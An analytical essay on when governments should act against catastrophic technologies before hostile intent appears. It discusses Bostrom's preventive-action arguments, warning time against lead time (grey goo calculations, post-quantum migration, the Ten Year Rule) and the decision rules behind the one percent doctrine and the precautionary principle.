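# Acting against catastrophic technologies before anyone shows hostile intent: the timing problem in defence planning

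## The argument for acting before hostile intent is visible

Defence planners judge a possible enemy by its capability, which is what it is able to do, and its intent, which is what it has decided to do. A state with long-range missiles can destroy a distant city, but most such states never decide to. Planners can count missiles and photograph factories, but only a few people know of a decision until an overt sign (a threat, a mobilisation or some visible preparation) reveals it.

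Some existing or foreseeable technologies could do irreversible damage to civilisation within days or weeks of first use, so waiting for an overt sign of a threat may be fatal. Warning time is the period between the first clear sign of a threat and irreversible harm. Lead time is the period a government needs to confirm the sign, decide what to do, and have a protective measure working. Waiting is safe only if warning time is longer than lead time. Suppose a country needs four years to develop and stock a countermeasure but expects only three weeks' warning. It would have to start almost four years before the first sign, when there may not yet be an enemy.

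This way of thinking is at least as old as the atomic bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a plan by advisers to the US State Department for international control of atomic energy, required danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other nations to act, alone or together. To create such signals, the plan would have made it illegal for any nation to own atomic weapons, fissile stockpiles or the plants that produce them. A government that seized a plant would then have no innocent explanation, and the seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent". The scheme relied on large plants and scarce materials that an international body could own and watch, whereas the later argument for acting early starts from technologies that may need neither.

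Strategists distinguish pre-emptive action, taken against an attack that is about to begin, from preventive action, taken against a danger that may arise later. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the archetype of pre-emption and Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq as a classic preventive attack. A state that pre-empts expects to be attacked at any moment and would rather strike first, while a state that attacks preventively expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight now. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, the strategist Colin Gray (2007) calls preventive war "shooting on suspicion" and separates it from a still looser category, precautionary war, in which the attacker suspects only that a threat might one day emerge. He argues that,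 with weapons of mass destruction, a state that waits for hostile behaviour to confirm its suspicion may be too late to shoot.

Preventive action can mean preparation or coercion, and much of the disagreement over acting early comes from confusing the two. Preparation means building defences, institutions or plans without coercing anyone, as when a government stocks vaccines or sets up disease monitoring. Coercion means restricting, arresting, sabotaging or attacking someone who has not yet done harm. Either can be a false alarm, meaning action against a threat that was not real, and failing to do either can be a missed threat. But a needless stockpile wastes money, whereas a needless air raid kills people and may start a war.

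### Bostrom's scenario of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made an unusually stark case for early coercion. The paper covers any danger that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In section 9.3, Bostrom asks governments to keep a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Like many writers on catastrophic technology, he uses "preemptive" where lawyers would say "preventive".

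He asks the reader to suppose that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. This then hypothetical machine takes a specification, chemical feedstock and energy, and builds a wide range of structures with atomic precision. In this scenario, people can already foresee that dangerous replicators, tiny machines that copy themselves and could destroy the biosphere, will be much easier to build than a defensive system that can stop them. Designs for such replicators may already be on the internet. All but the last few stages of the research have been openly published, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.

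From this starting point, Bostrom confidently predicts that assemblers will reach "rogue nations", then hate groups and perhaps eventually lone psychopaths, and that sooner or later somebody will release a replicator. The only option he sees is to stop the technology from spreading until reliable countermeasures are in place. He proposes that states limit the uses of assemblers for a time, without banning them, and accept thorough monitoring. He hopes that most would sign up willingly. If any refused, the others would first press them to join and, if every effort at persuasion failed, would use force or the threat of force.

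The refusing state may have threatened nobody and may want assemblers for medicine or industry. Bostrom still holds that its decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", because it puts the rest of the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. This standard judges a government by the risk it imposes on others, whatever its intent. It is defensible, since the law also punishes reckless drivers who wish nobody harm, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the risk. Anyone who fires missiles at random knows that people may die, but a government that licenses an assembler laboratory may sincerely deny that the danger exists, a dispute that Bostrom's scenario avoids by assuming the danger is real.

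He also expects people to demand proof. Democracies find it hard to act decisively before the public has seen what is at stake, but waiting for a demonstration is "decidedly not an option, because it might itself be the end". He therefore wants people to debate the morality of such a case ahead of time, as a form of preparation. He thinks force should be decisive enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level and go no further. The intervening states might also owe compensation to the people of the offending country, many of whom bear little or no blame for what their leaders did.

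A few paragraphs later, Bostrom writes that if a technology needs no rare materials or large plants, a ban would be exceedingly difficult to enforce completely, and that with machines that replicate in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Force against a state that refuses the ban can then only delay the danger. In that part of the paper, he favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the defence is in place before many independent powers acquire the means of attack.

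### The passage on timing in 2019

Seventeen years later, Bostrom put the matter more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks whether one of them is black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals and at coordinating with each other. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

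Bostrom doubts that governments could build what they need in time if they waited for a specific danger to appear. His main evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Somebody has to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant state agrees, another may have changed its mind. He also cites a success, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so the history shows only that cooperation can be slow. A dominant power could impose a solution faster, but he notes that a state strong enough to do that already amounts to a weak form of world government, and nobody can arrange that quickly either.

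The time between a danger becoming clear to everyone and protection having to work could therefore be short. It "could even be negative", he adds. If people can plausibly deny the danger, or if officials cannot explain it without spreading the dangerous knowledge, general agreement comes only after the protection needed to be working.

Policing inside a country faces the same difficulty. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. In an unfavourable case, the "lead time", which planners would call warning time, could be "as short as hours or days" before the harm. Bostrom contrasts this with the many years it would take to build a surveillance system able to catch someone who acted on the blogger's explanation. The example is invented, and he does not estimate how often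 warnings would be that brief, but the possibility makes it imprudent to assume there will be time to react. The likelihood of so short a warning surely differs between a pathogen and a missile.

### The premises, and two conclusions

Bostrom never sets his reasoning out as a list, but the two papers together supply an argument with five premises:

1. The harm would be fast and irreversible.
2. A defence takes longer to get working than the warning will last.
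3. Preparation for an attack stays hidden or looks like ordinary work.
4. Someone will eventually use the technology to do the harm.
5. The proposed measure works, and costs less than it saves.

For technologies that spread widely, Premise 4 follows mostly from arithmetic. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. They are undeterrable actors, meaning that they would cause mass destruction even if certain to be caught. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. If each person with access has an independent chance *p* of belonging to it, the chance that at least one of *N* people does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people have access, 63 per cent if a million do, and more than 99 per cent if five million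 do.

Bostrom guesses that halving the number of potential malicious users would cut the risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one malicious user or many thousands to bring disaster, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving their number therefore helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. That gap is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is between a tenth and a twentieth of the possibilities if they span three to six powers of ten.

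None of this applies to a technology that only a handful of states can build. For those cases, Bostrom argues from incentives. If the side that strikes first survives and the other does not, even a government with ordinary motives has reason to strike first.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) challenged the factual background to premise 4 in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom's paper before its journal publication. He had not yet seen data showing that small groups become able to do more damage over time, and he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked and found no strong trend. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that mass destruction is already becoming easier, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who is worried about a single discovery that would immediately break the trend. Still, without a historical trend to support it, premise 4 rests on what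 could be invented.

The five premises support a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak one is that governments should prepare early. It needs premises 1 and 2, but instead of premise 4 it needs only a chance of attack large enough to be worth insuring against. It does not need premise 3, which explains why warning may be short, because warning can be short for other reasons. Premise 5 is fairly easy to meet, because many defences have other benefits. Disease monitoring, stocks of antidotes and rehearsed quarantine procedures, which Bostrom gave as examples in 2002, would help against ordinary epidemics even if no attacker ever appeared.

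The strong conclusion, that governments should coerce early, needs much more support. The mere possibility of misuse does not justify bombing a laboratory, so premise 4 has to be highly probable for the particular technology and the people who hold it. Premise 5 has to account for the deaths an attack would cause, the risk of a wider war, and how other governments would react. RAND's analysts expected preventive attacks to deter some states from seeking nuclear weapons and to convince others that they needed them more. Hanson raises a related worry, citing the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law". One can find extreme and unlikely scenarios in which stronger government powers save the world and others in which those powers ruin it, and it may be very hard to weigh one set against the other.

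Premise 3 further weakens the strong conclusion. If preparing an attack looks like ordinary work, a government that acts on appearances will sometimes strike people who were doing nothing dangerous. RAND's analysts saw this problem even with conventional armies, whose preparations are conspicuous. Without information from spies or intercepted messages, an observer may be unable to tell preparations for an attack from a feint or a defensive measure. Bostrom's 2002 scenario avoids this problem because the refusing state openly declines regulation, and because he treats the unregulated capability itself as the offence. The problem would return if a state signed the agreement and cheated.

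How much of this argument Bostrom asserts differs between his 2002 and 2019 papers. In 2002 he stipulates that attack will be much easier than defence, that other laboratories are close behind, and that failure to act would "with high probability" lead to catastrophe. Granting these suppositions means granting premises 1 and 2 and most of premise 4. He gives premise 5 less attention, saying how force should be limited but not arguing that it would succeed. In 2019 he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger policing and world governance, because readers already know them, and does not judge the overall balance. He claims only that there is a reason for such measures, which other reasons might outweigh. In practice, he suggests starting with partial measures,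 such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, outbreak monitoring and air filtration. These are preparation or fairly mild restriction, much less forceful than the ultimatum of 2002.

### Whether smaller disasters come first

A sceptic can accept that defences are slow to build and still choose to wait, because most dangers cause smaller disasters first. People learned from epidemics, car accidents and industrial accidents such as those at Chernobyl and Bhopal, and could apply those lessons to later ones. On this view, the first misuse of a new technology will be bad but survivable, and governments will then act with better evidence and more public support than any theoretical argument could give them.

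Bostrom answered this point in 2002 by arguing that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks. It requires survivors who can learn, so he calls the reactive approach "unworkable" for a danger that ends civilisation. He argues that governments must instead look ahead and accept the expense and moral burden of preventive action. He makes an exception for meteors, since small impacts help scientists estimate the odds of large ones, but finds no precedent for most of the serious existential risks. He is right that nobody could learn from a first disaster that ended civilisation, but his argument doesn't show that a technology's first disaster will be that severe. The lack of precedent makes waiting dangerous, but it also means there is no record from which to estimate how often a technology causes such a disaster without causing a survivable one first.

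By 2019 he had conceded part of the objection. He thought that if several cities had already been destroyed, the public would back drastic measures, even jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He worried about dangers that come without such proof, because the will to act against them might never form.

Smaller disasters do not reliably prompt preparation for larger ones. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the web forum LessWrong that argues for halting the development of more powerful AI, uses COVID-19 as its example. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet according to the essay, societies have since done surprisingly little of the stockpiling, wastewater monitoring and air cleaning that would protect them from another. This is a single case from an advocacy essay, but it counts against relying on a catastrophe to prompt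 preparation.

By contrast, the smaller disaster of 11 September 2001 led to both useful preparation and coercion based on a false alarm. Bostrom had urged more spending on counter-terrorism, civil defence and disease monitoring, and he added a note to his 2002 paper saying that American priorities had since moved in that direction. After the attacks, the US government also announced that it might strike enemies before an attack was imminent. It invaded Iraq in 2003, but *Striking First* records that Iraq turned out to have no large arsenal of biological and chemical weapons and no substantial nuclear weapons programme.

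So where the objection holds, it mainly weakens the strong conclusion. If a survivable disaster is likely to come first, a government has good reason to delay attacking anybody until it knows more, but much less reason to delay preparing. Crises make new policy possible, as noted in the LessWrong essay, and governments often adopt whatever was ready and looked easy at the time.

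## Comparing the warning expected with the time a defence takes

A planner's first test is whether lead time fits inside warning time. If C is the time to confirm a sign, D the time to decide, B the time to get the protective measure working and W the warning time, waiting is safe only when

C + D + B ≤ W.

If the left side is larger, work has to begin at least C + D + B − W before the first sign appears.

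Suppose health officials expect six months between the first sign that somebody is preparing a dangerous virus and an outbreak that nobody can contain. They would need a month to confirm the sign, a month to decide, and eighteen months to develop and distribute a vaccine. The response would take twenty months, so they would have to start at least fourteen months before the first sign. If they had already developed and stocked the vaccine, and distribution took two months, the response would take four months, and they could safely wait for a sign before vaccinating anybody. But vaccines expire and trained staff leave, so the response time would grow again if nobody paid to replace them.

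Nobody knows when the first sign will come, so "fourteen months before the first sign" can't be converted into a calendar date. Suppose a defence must start four years before the first sign, and the chance of that sign appearing is 2 per cent in any year. A government that starts today still has about an 8 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁴) that the sign will come too early. If it starts next year, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. The test therefore seldom gives a date after which it is simply too late to start. In this example, each year of delay saves money and adds a little under two percentage points of risk. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the harm the defence is meant to prevent and the cost of the defence.

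The terms also affect one another. Officials who demand more certainty lengthen C, which leaves less of the warning period in which to act. Averages can also mislead, because a planner who expects twelve months' warning and a ten-month lead time will still often be late if either figure can be wrong by six months.

### How fast could self-replicating machines spread?

Two years before Bostrom published his scenario of dangerous replicators, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly such machines could turn all living matter into more of themselves, a prospect known as "grey goo". No such machine has been built, and Freitas thought one would be hard to build and very unlikely to arise by accident. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle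 (2004) still treated the danger as a future one and described design rules to prevent it, such as making replicators depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. The 2000 calculation shows how much an estimate of warning time can change as each physical limit is taken into account.

Freitas began with growth alone. If a population of machines starts with mass M₀ and each machine takes a time τ to copy itself, then after time *t* the population's mass is at most

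M(*t*) = M₀e^(*t*/τ).

He took the smallest plausible machine to weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and estimated that the biosphere holds enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them. Growing from the first mass to the second takes about 76 copying times, or just over two hours if the copying time is 100 seconds. This assumes that each part of a new machine starts working as soon as that part is finished. If each copy has to be complete before it starts copying, the population doubles every 100 seconds and needs about 109 doublings, which take about three hours.

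Almost nothing would be visible for most of that time. Seventeen minutes before the end, with ten doublings left, the machines would have only a thousandth of their final mass.

The two-hour figure also assumes that the machines have food beside them wherever they are. Freitas calculated that winds of about 10 metres per second would spread them around the world in about 30 days from a single release site, or about 3 days from 100 evenly spaced sites, since the time falls with the square root of the number of sites. Distance would give people some time to respond after a single laboratory accident, but much less after a deliberate release in many places. Freitas concluded that the time needed for dispersal could not, by itself, rule out a very fast catastrophe.

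Waste heat changes the result far more. With the designs he considered foreseeable, building a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 megajoules. The Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets hotter, so a given temperature limits how fast the machines can work. Once they reach that limit, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. If the machines kept the average surface temperature from rising above 27°C, compared with about 15°C today, they would reach the limit after converting 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. The remaining 17 doublings, which would otherwise take less than half an hour, would take about seven months. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about twelve days.

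Freitas calculated that replication slow enough to raise temperatures by only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists, would take some 20 months. Faster replication would produce more heat and be easier to detect. He wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for artificial hot spots. This would provide the first sign sooner and so lengthen W.

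The faster these machines work, the harder they are to conceal, because of the heat they produce. This tradeoff does not apply to every danger. A pathogen that spreads for a week before anyone falls ill can be both fast and hidden. The claim "within days" therefore needs checking for each technology, by asking what limits its speed and what would reveal a fast version.

In one of Freitas's scenarios the warning is much shorter. He imagined solar-powered machines that float in the air and take their carbon from it, multiplying until they block out the sun. With a copying time of 2,750 seconds, they would dim sunlight by 1 per cent after about 1.85 days, enough for existing instruments to detect, and blot it out after 2 days, leaving about three and a half hours' warning. If instruments first detect exponential growth at a fraction *f* of its full extent, the time remaining is τ ln(1/*f*),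 where τ is the copying time. Because the warning grows only logarithmically, even much more sensitive instruments add little time. Freitas suggested that improved dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of full blackout. By the formula, detection at a hundred-millionth would require instruments a million times more sensitive than those that detect 1 per cent dimming, but would give only about 14 hours' warning.

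He compared this with a clean-up fleet, made in advance and launched from a million sites, that would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. That is longer than 14 hours, let alone three and a half. But Freitas pointed out that the replicating machines would block one another's sunlight once the sky was dark, so their growth would stop being exponential. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, which would give the fleet time to catch up. If people and crops can survive a few dark days, the point of irreversible harm comes well after the blackout, and W is longer than it first appeared. If the fleet did not already exist, a government would have to develop an advanced technology and manufacture it on a huge scale in about ten weeks.

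The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusions far too reassuring. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the machines are meant to consume the whole biosphere without anybody noticing. He is right that 20 months is not the warning time, because it covers the whole process and a defender can use only the part after detection. Machines not designed to hide would be easier to detect but would also finish sooner.

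Finney next objected that Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram came from an estimate for designs in which nobody was trying to save energy, whereas a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try hard to save it. By Freitas's own reckoning, plants already use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. His warning that the process might take as little as 76 seconds at the best efficiency thought possible in theory goes too far, because Freitas got that figure by ignoring heat and assuming a one-second copying time that he called probably unachievable. But the three-week figure follows directly from Freitas's method, and it is short enough to change what a government would need to have ready.

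The most damaging objection is about B. Finney complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. Freitas had described a patrol of about 10²¹ microscopic monitors, one of several proposed shields against replicators, that would inspect every cell of every plant and animal about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that cruder destructive machines would come long before it. If so, even a full 20 months of warning would be far too little for a government that had not already started building the defence.

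### Replacing encryption before somebody breaks it

Encryption is a more practical case, because engineers already have a defence and can estimate how long it takes to install. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve some of these problems. Mathematicians have developed replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, that they expect to withstand such a machine.

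The mathematician Michele Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, compares three quantities. X is the number of years data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it will take to migrate to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. Mosca's rule is "If X + Y > Z, then worry."

Y corresponds to lead time and Z to warning time, except that Mosca counts both from today. He includes X because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message now and read it years later, once the means exist. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, has warned that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Changing the encryption once the means to break it exist will not protect messages that have already been recorded.

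Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years (X), needs seven years to migrate to new encryption (Y), and expects its old encryption to last for twelve (Z). Then X + Y is 17, which exceeds Z by five years. Any record the hospital sends under the old encryption after year two will become readable while it should still be secret, and the hospital will keep sending such records until it finishes migrating in year seven. To avoid this, it would have to finish within two years, ten years before it expects anyone to be able to break the old encryption.

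For some uses X hardly matters. A digital signature on a software update only has to be unforgeable while computers still trust it, so the main question is whether Y is larger than Z. If it is, in Mosca's words, systems will collapse "with no quick fix".

Z is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) surveyed 26 experts, who thought progress towards a code-breaking quantum computer had accelerated. The survey put the chance of one appearing within ten years at between 28 and 49 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. The US government's deadline for federal migration was then 2035. At those odds, an agency that finished at the deadline faced about a quarter to a half chance that such a computer would arrive first, even if none of its data had to stay secret for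 long. An executive order in 2026 brought the deadline forward to 2030.

Z can also run out because of a mathematical discovery, without a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards institute. They had already told the US government and did not publish their methods. A mathematical discovery can shorten Z overnight, and outsiders may not know that anyone has made it, whereas a quantum computer takes years to build and outsiders can follow at least some of the progress.

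Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged those who own, run or supply national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reported. But on the day it urged acceleration, it also joined two other US bodies in saying that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. These statements are compatible because, under Mosca's inequality, haste is warranted whenever migration is slow enough, even if nobody can break the code yet.

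OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to complete their own migration "several years out". They now aim to finish by the middle of 2027, and sooner for their most critical systems. Official deadlines moved less, because governments had set them before the December warning. Operators buying new equipment for US national security systems must choose quantum-resistant products from January 2027, and by 2030 they must phase out older systems that cannot run the new algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to its existing timetable, which sets a deadline of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work. It advised most other users to take a measured approach.

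If two companies can cut several years to months, part of their original Y was a choice about priorities. But few hospitals or water companies have comparable engineers, and Mosca had warned that rushed migration would be expensive and disruptive and would leave new vulnerabilities. Y also differs between systems within the same organisation. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* quotes the NSA as saying that many servers can be made safer at once by changing their settings. Other equipment checks its own software with keys built into the hardware, and the owner may have to replace the equipment altogether. An average Y for the whole organisation would hide the systems that are certain to be late.

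The new post-quantum standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by an unreleased version of its model Claude, on the mathematics behind two of them. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, and experts advised organisations to keep migrating, since the older algorithms are weaker against quantum computers. But the finding strengthens the case for crypto-agility, which means building systems so that one algorithm can be swapped for another quickly. An organisation that builds this in now makes the next Y much shorter, so it does not need to predict which algorithm will fail next.

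### Assuming ten years' warning

Governments have sometimes set W by decree. In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight a great war for ten years, which became known as the Ten Year Rule. In 1928, at the urging of Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, the government made the rule renew itself, so that on any given date planners were to assume there would be no major war for the next ten years. Officials would review the assumption annually, but it would stay in force unless somebody acted to stop it.

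The 1919 version was correct as a forecast, since no great war came before 1929. The rolling version became false in September 1929, ten years before Britain declared war on Germany. Nobody could have known this at the time, because Germany was a republic, largely disarmed by treaty, and Hitler did not take power until 1933.

The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai. In their annual review that year, Britain's military chiefs argued that the assumption was no longer tenable and that British possessions in Asia were badly exposed. Ministers therefore learned of the failure from an overt act of aggression, though not by the country that would bring Britain into the war. They had seven and a half years left before that war and did not use all of them. During the Depression, the Cabinet added that ending the rule did not justify raising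 military spending without regard to the economy. A committee to identify the worst gaps in Britain's defences did not meet until late 1933, and large-scale rearmament came later still. In the terms of the test, D alone took about two years.

The rule had also lengthened B. With few orders through the 1920s, arms manufacturers closed plants or turned to other work, and skilled workers left. When Britain began to rearm, it had to rebuild some of its capacity to make weapons before it could make them. Assuming a long warning can therefore be self-defeating, because a government that relies on the assumption loses the factories and staff it would need to rearm within ten years.

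Britain still had reasons not to rearm in 1925. Most aircraft bought that year would have been useless by 1939, and money was scarce. A cheaper option would have been to keep B short by keeping designers and factories at work on small orders, and to require those who wanted to renew the assumption each year to justify it.

Australia gave up a similar assumption although no one had invaded it. For decades its planners had expected ten years' warning of a major conventional attack. They reasoned that no likely enemy had the ships, aircraft and bases to mount one, and that an enemy would need years to acquire them and would be seen doing so. Their warning time was an estimate of how long a rival would take to build the capability, regardless of its intent.

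By the late 2010s China had built much of that capability. Paul Dibb and Richard Brabin-Smith, two former senior defence officials, argued in 2017 that Australia could no longer count on such long warning. In its *2020 Defence Strategic Update*, the government agreed that ten years' warning was no longer an appropriate basis for planning. It cited the growth of military forces in the region and the speed with which states could now use them, but did not claim that anyone had decided to attack. Once a rival has the means to attack, only a change in its intentions is left to watch for, and that can happen quickly and out of sight. The 2024 *National Defence Strategy* maintained that Australia no longer had ten years' warning, and committed the government to a new strategy every two years so that its assumptions are reviewed on a fixed schedule.

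War showed that Britain's assumption had been wrong. Australia's assumption was about how much notice an attack would give, not whether one would come, so years of peace would not show that Australia was wrong to drop it. In 2021 Australia chose to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and it expects the first in the early 2030s, so this part of its defence will still take about as long to arrive as the warning it had just stopped counting on.

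## How much evidence justifies acting, and who decides

Short warning is a reason to act early only if acting would help. The threat may not be real, the measure may fail, and some measures could cause a disaster of their own. A planner can weigh these possibilities with six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody stops it.
- *C* is the cost of acting now (no longer the time needed to confirm a sign).
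- *e* is the chance that acting now prevents the loss.
- *q* is the chance of preventing it after waiting for a clear sign.
- *d* is the chance that acting now causes a disaster about as bad as the one feared.

A government that waits should expect to lose *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. One that acts now should expect to lose *C* + *dL* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Leaving aside the cost of a late response, acting now is better when

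*C* + *dL* < *p*(*e* − *q*)*L*.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe (*p*) is 2 per cent, the loss (*L*) is 100,000 units of harm, and early action would work 60 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.6). If a late response would work half the time (*q* = 0.5), early action adds ten percentage points to the chance of success and is worth up to 200 units. If a late response would almost always fail (*q* = 0.05), early action is worth up to 1,100. But if acting early has a 1.1 per cent chance (*d*) of causing a loss of the same size, the expected harm is also 1,100, cancelling the gain even if the measure costs nothing. In this second case, a one-point error in *d* changes the result almost twice as much as a one-point error in *p*.

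The same inequality shows how much evidence a measure needs. The probability of the threat, *p*, must be at least (*C* + *dL*) / ((*e* − *q*)*L*). With *q* still at 0.05, a stockpile that costs 150, works 30 per cent of the time and cannot start a disaster is worth buying once *p* passes 0.6 per cent. For a war that costs 400, works 60 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a comparable disaster, *p* must exceed 2.5 per cent. If that chance of disaster is 5 per cent instead, the threshold rises to nearly 10 per cent. If early action is no more likely to succeed than late action, no amount of evidence justifies it.

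The side benefits of mild measures also offset part of *C*. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), the terrorism scholar Stern and the law professor Wiener recommend much the same comparison. They would add the reduction in the feared risk to any side benefits, then subtract the costs and any new risks the measure creates.

The new risks created by acting are easy to overlook when the danger of doing nothing is growing. *Just Strike*, a thesis by the US Air Force officer John Huntsman (2018) on when a commander may strike first, gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. Soviet missiles in Cuba made a possible attack on the United States more severe (raising *L*) and shortened the warning of it (lowering *q*), so the risk of inaction rose even if Moscow was no more willing to attack than before. But Huntsman thinks an American air strike would probably have led to global nuclear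 war, which would make *d* large enough to outweigh both changes.

### Treating one per cent as a certainty

In November 2001, CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The suspicion had some basis, because a Libyan informant had told the CIA that an organisation co-founded by one of the scientists had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons, according to the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*.

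Cheney was right that a 1 per cent chance can be too large to ignore. Stern and Wiener calculate that a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 500,000 people is an expected loss of 5,000 lives a year. They would add a premium if people find one mass disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths. But treating the 1 per cent as a certainty raises the expected loss to 500,000 lives a year, and it distorts the comparison with other risks even more. With *e* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.05, a government that puts *p* at 1 per cent should accept at most a 0.55 per cent chance of causing a comparable disaster. A government that treats *p* as 100 per cent would accept a 55 per cent chance, so it could go ahead with a measure that was more likely than not to cause the kind of catastrophe it feared.

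The doctrine is much easier to defend as a rule for deciding what to investigate. Questioning a few scientists takes few resources and is very unlikely to start a war. Suskind thought the doctrine went well beyond investigation. In a passage quoted in Paulos's *Who's Counting* (2006), he writes that officials set the bar for evidence so low "that the word itself almost didn't apply". Yet as Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out, the Bush administration plainly did not treat every 1 per cent threat as certain. It could not have, because a government that treats every such threat as certain has no way to rank them, so officials must have chosen among them on other grounds.

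### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers had been arguing about action under uncertainty for years before Cheney's remark. Governments agreed in the Rio Declaration, at a UN conference in 1992, that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This modest version of the precautionary principle fits the decision rule well, because it takes into account both an uncertain threat and the cost of dealing with it.

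A stronger version shifts the burden of proof, so that whoever runs a suspect activity must show that it is safe. Stern and Wiener argue that the American and British governments did this before invading Iraq, when they required Saddam Hussein to prove that he had no banned weapons. A London Review of Books (2004) essay likewise described Tony Blair's case for the war as the precautionary principle in action. But Iraq had almost no way to pass the test. If Hussein had disclosed some weapons, he would have aroused suspicion that he was hiding more, and if he had denied having any, his accusers would have called it stonewalling. Officials who take every possible answer as confirmation are no longer estimating *p*. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, complained that for the Bush administration "unaccounted for" had come to mean "existing".

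The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally to the strong version of the precautionary principle, and the Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* applies his objection to defence policy. Every course of action creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids all of them. People find it useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Stern and Wiener saw this selectiveness in politics, where the left tends to favour precaution about health and the environment and oppose it in national security, while the right tends to do the reverse.

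In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein supports extra precautions against irreversible or catastrophic harms. If regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he advises them to buy an "option", meaning that they pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

### What a delay can buy

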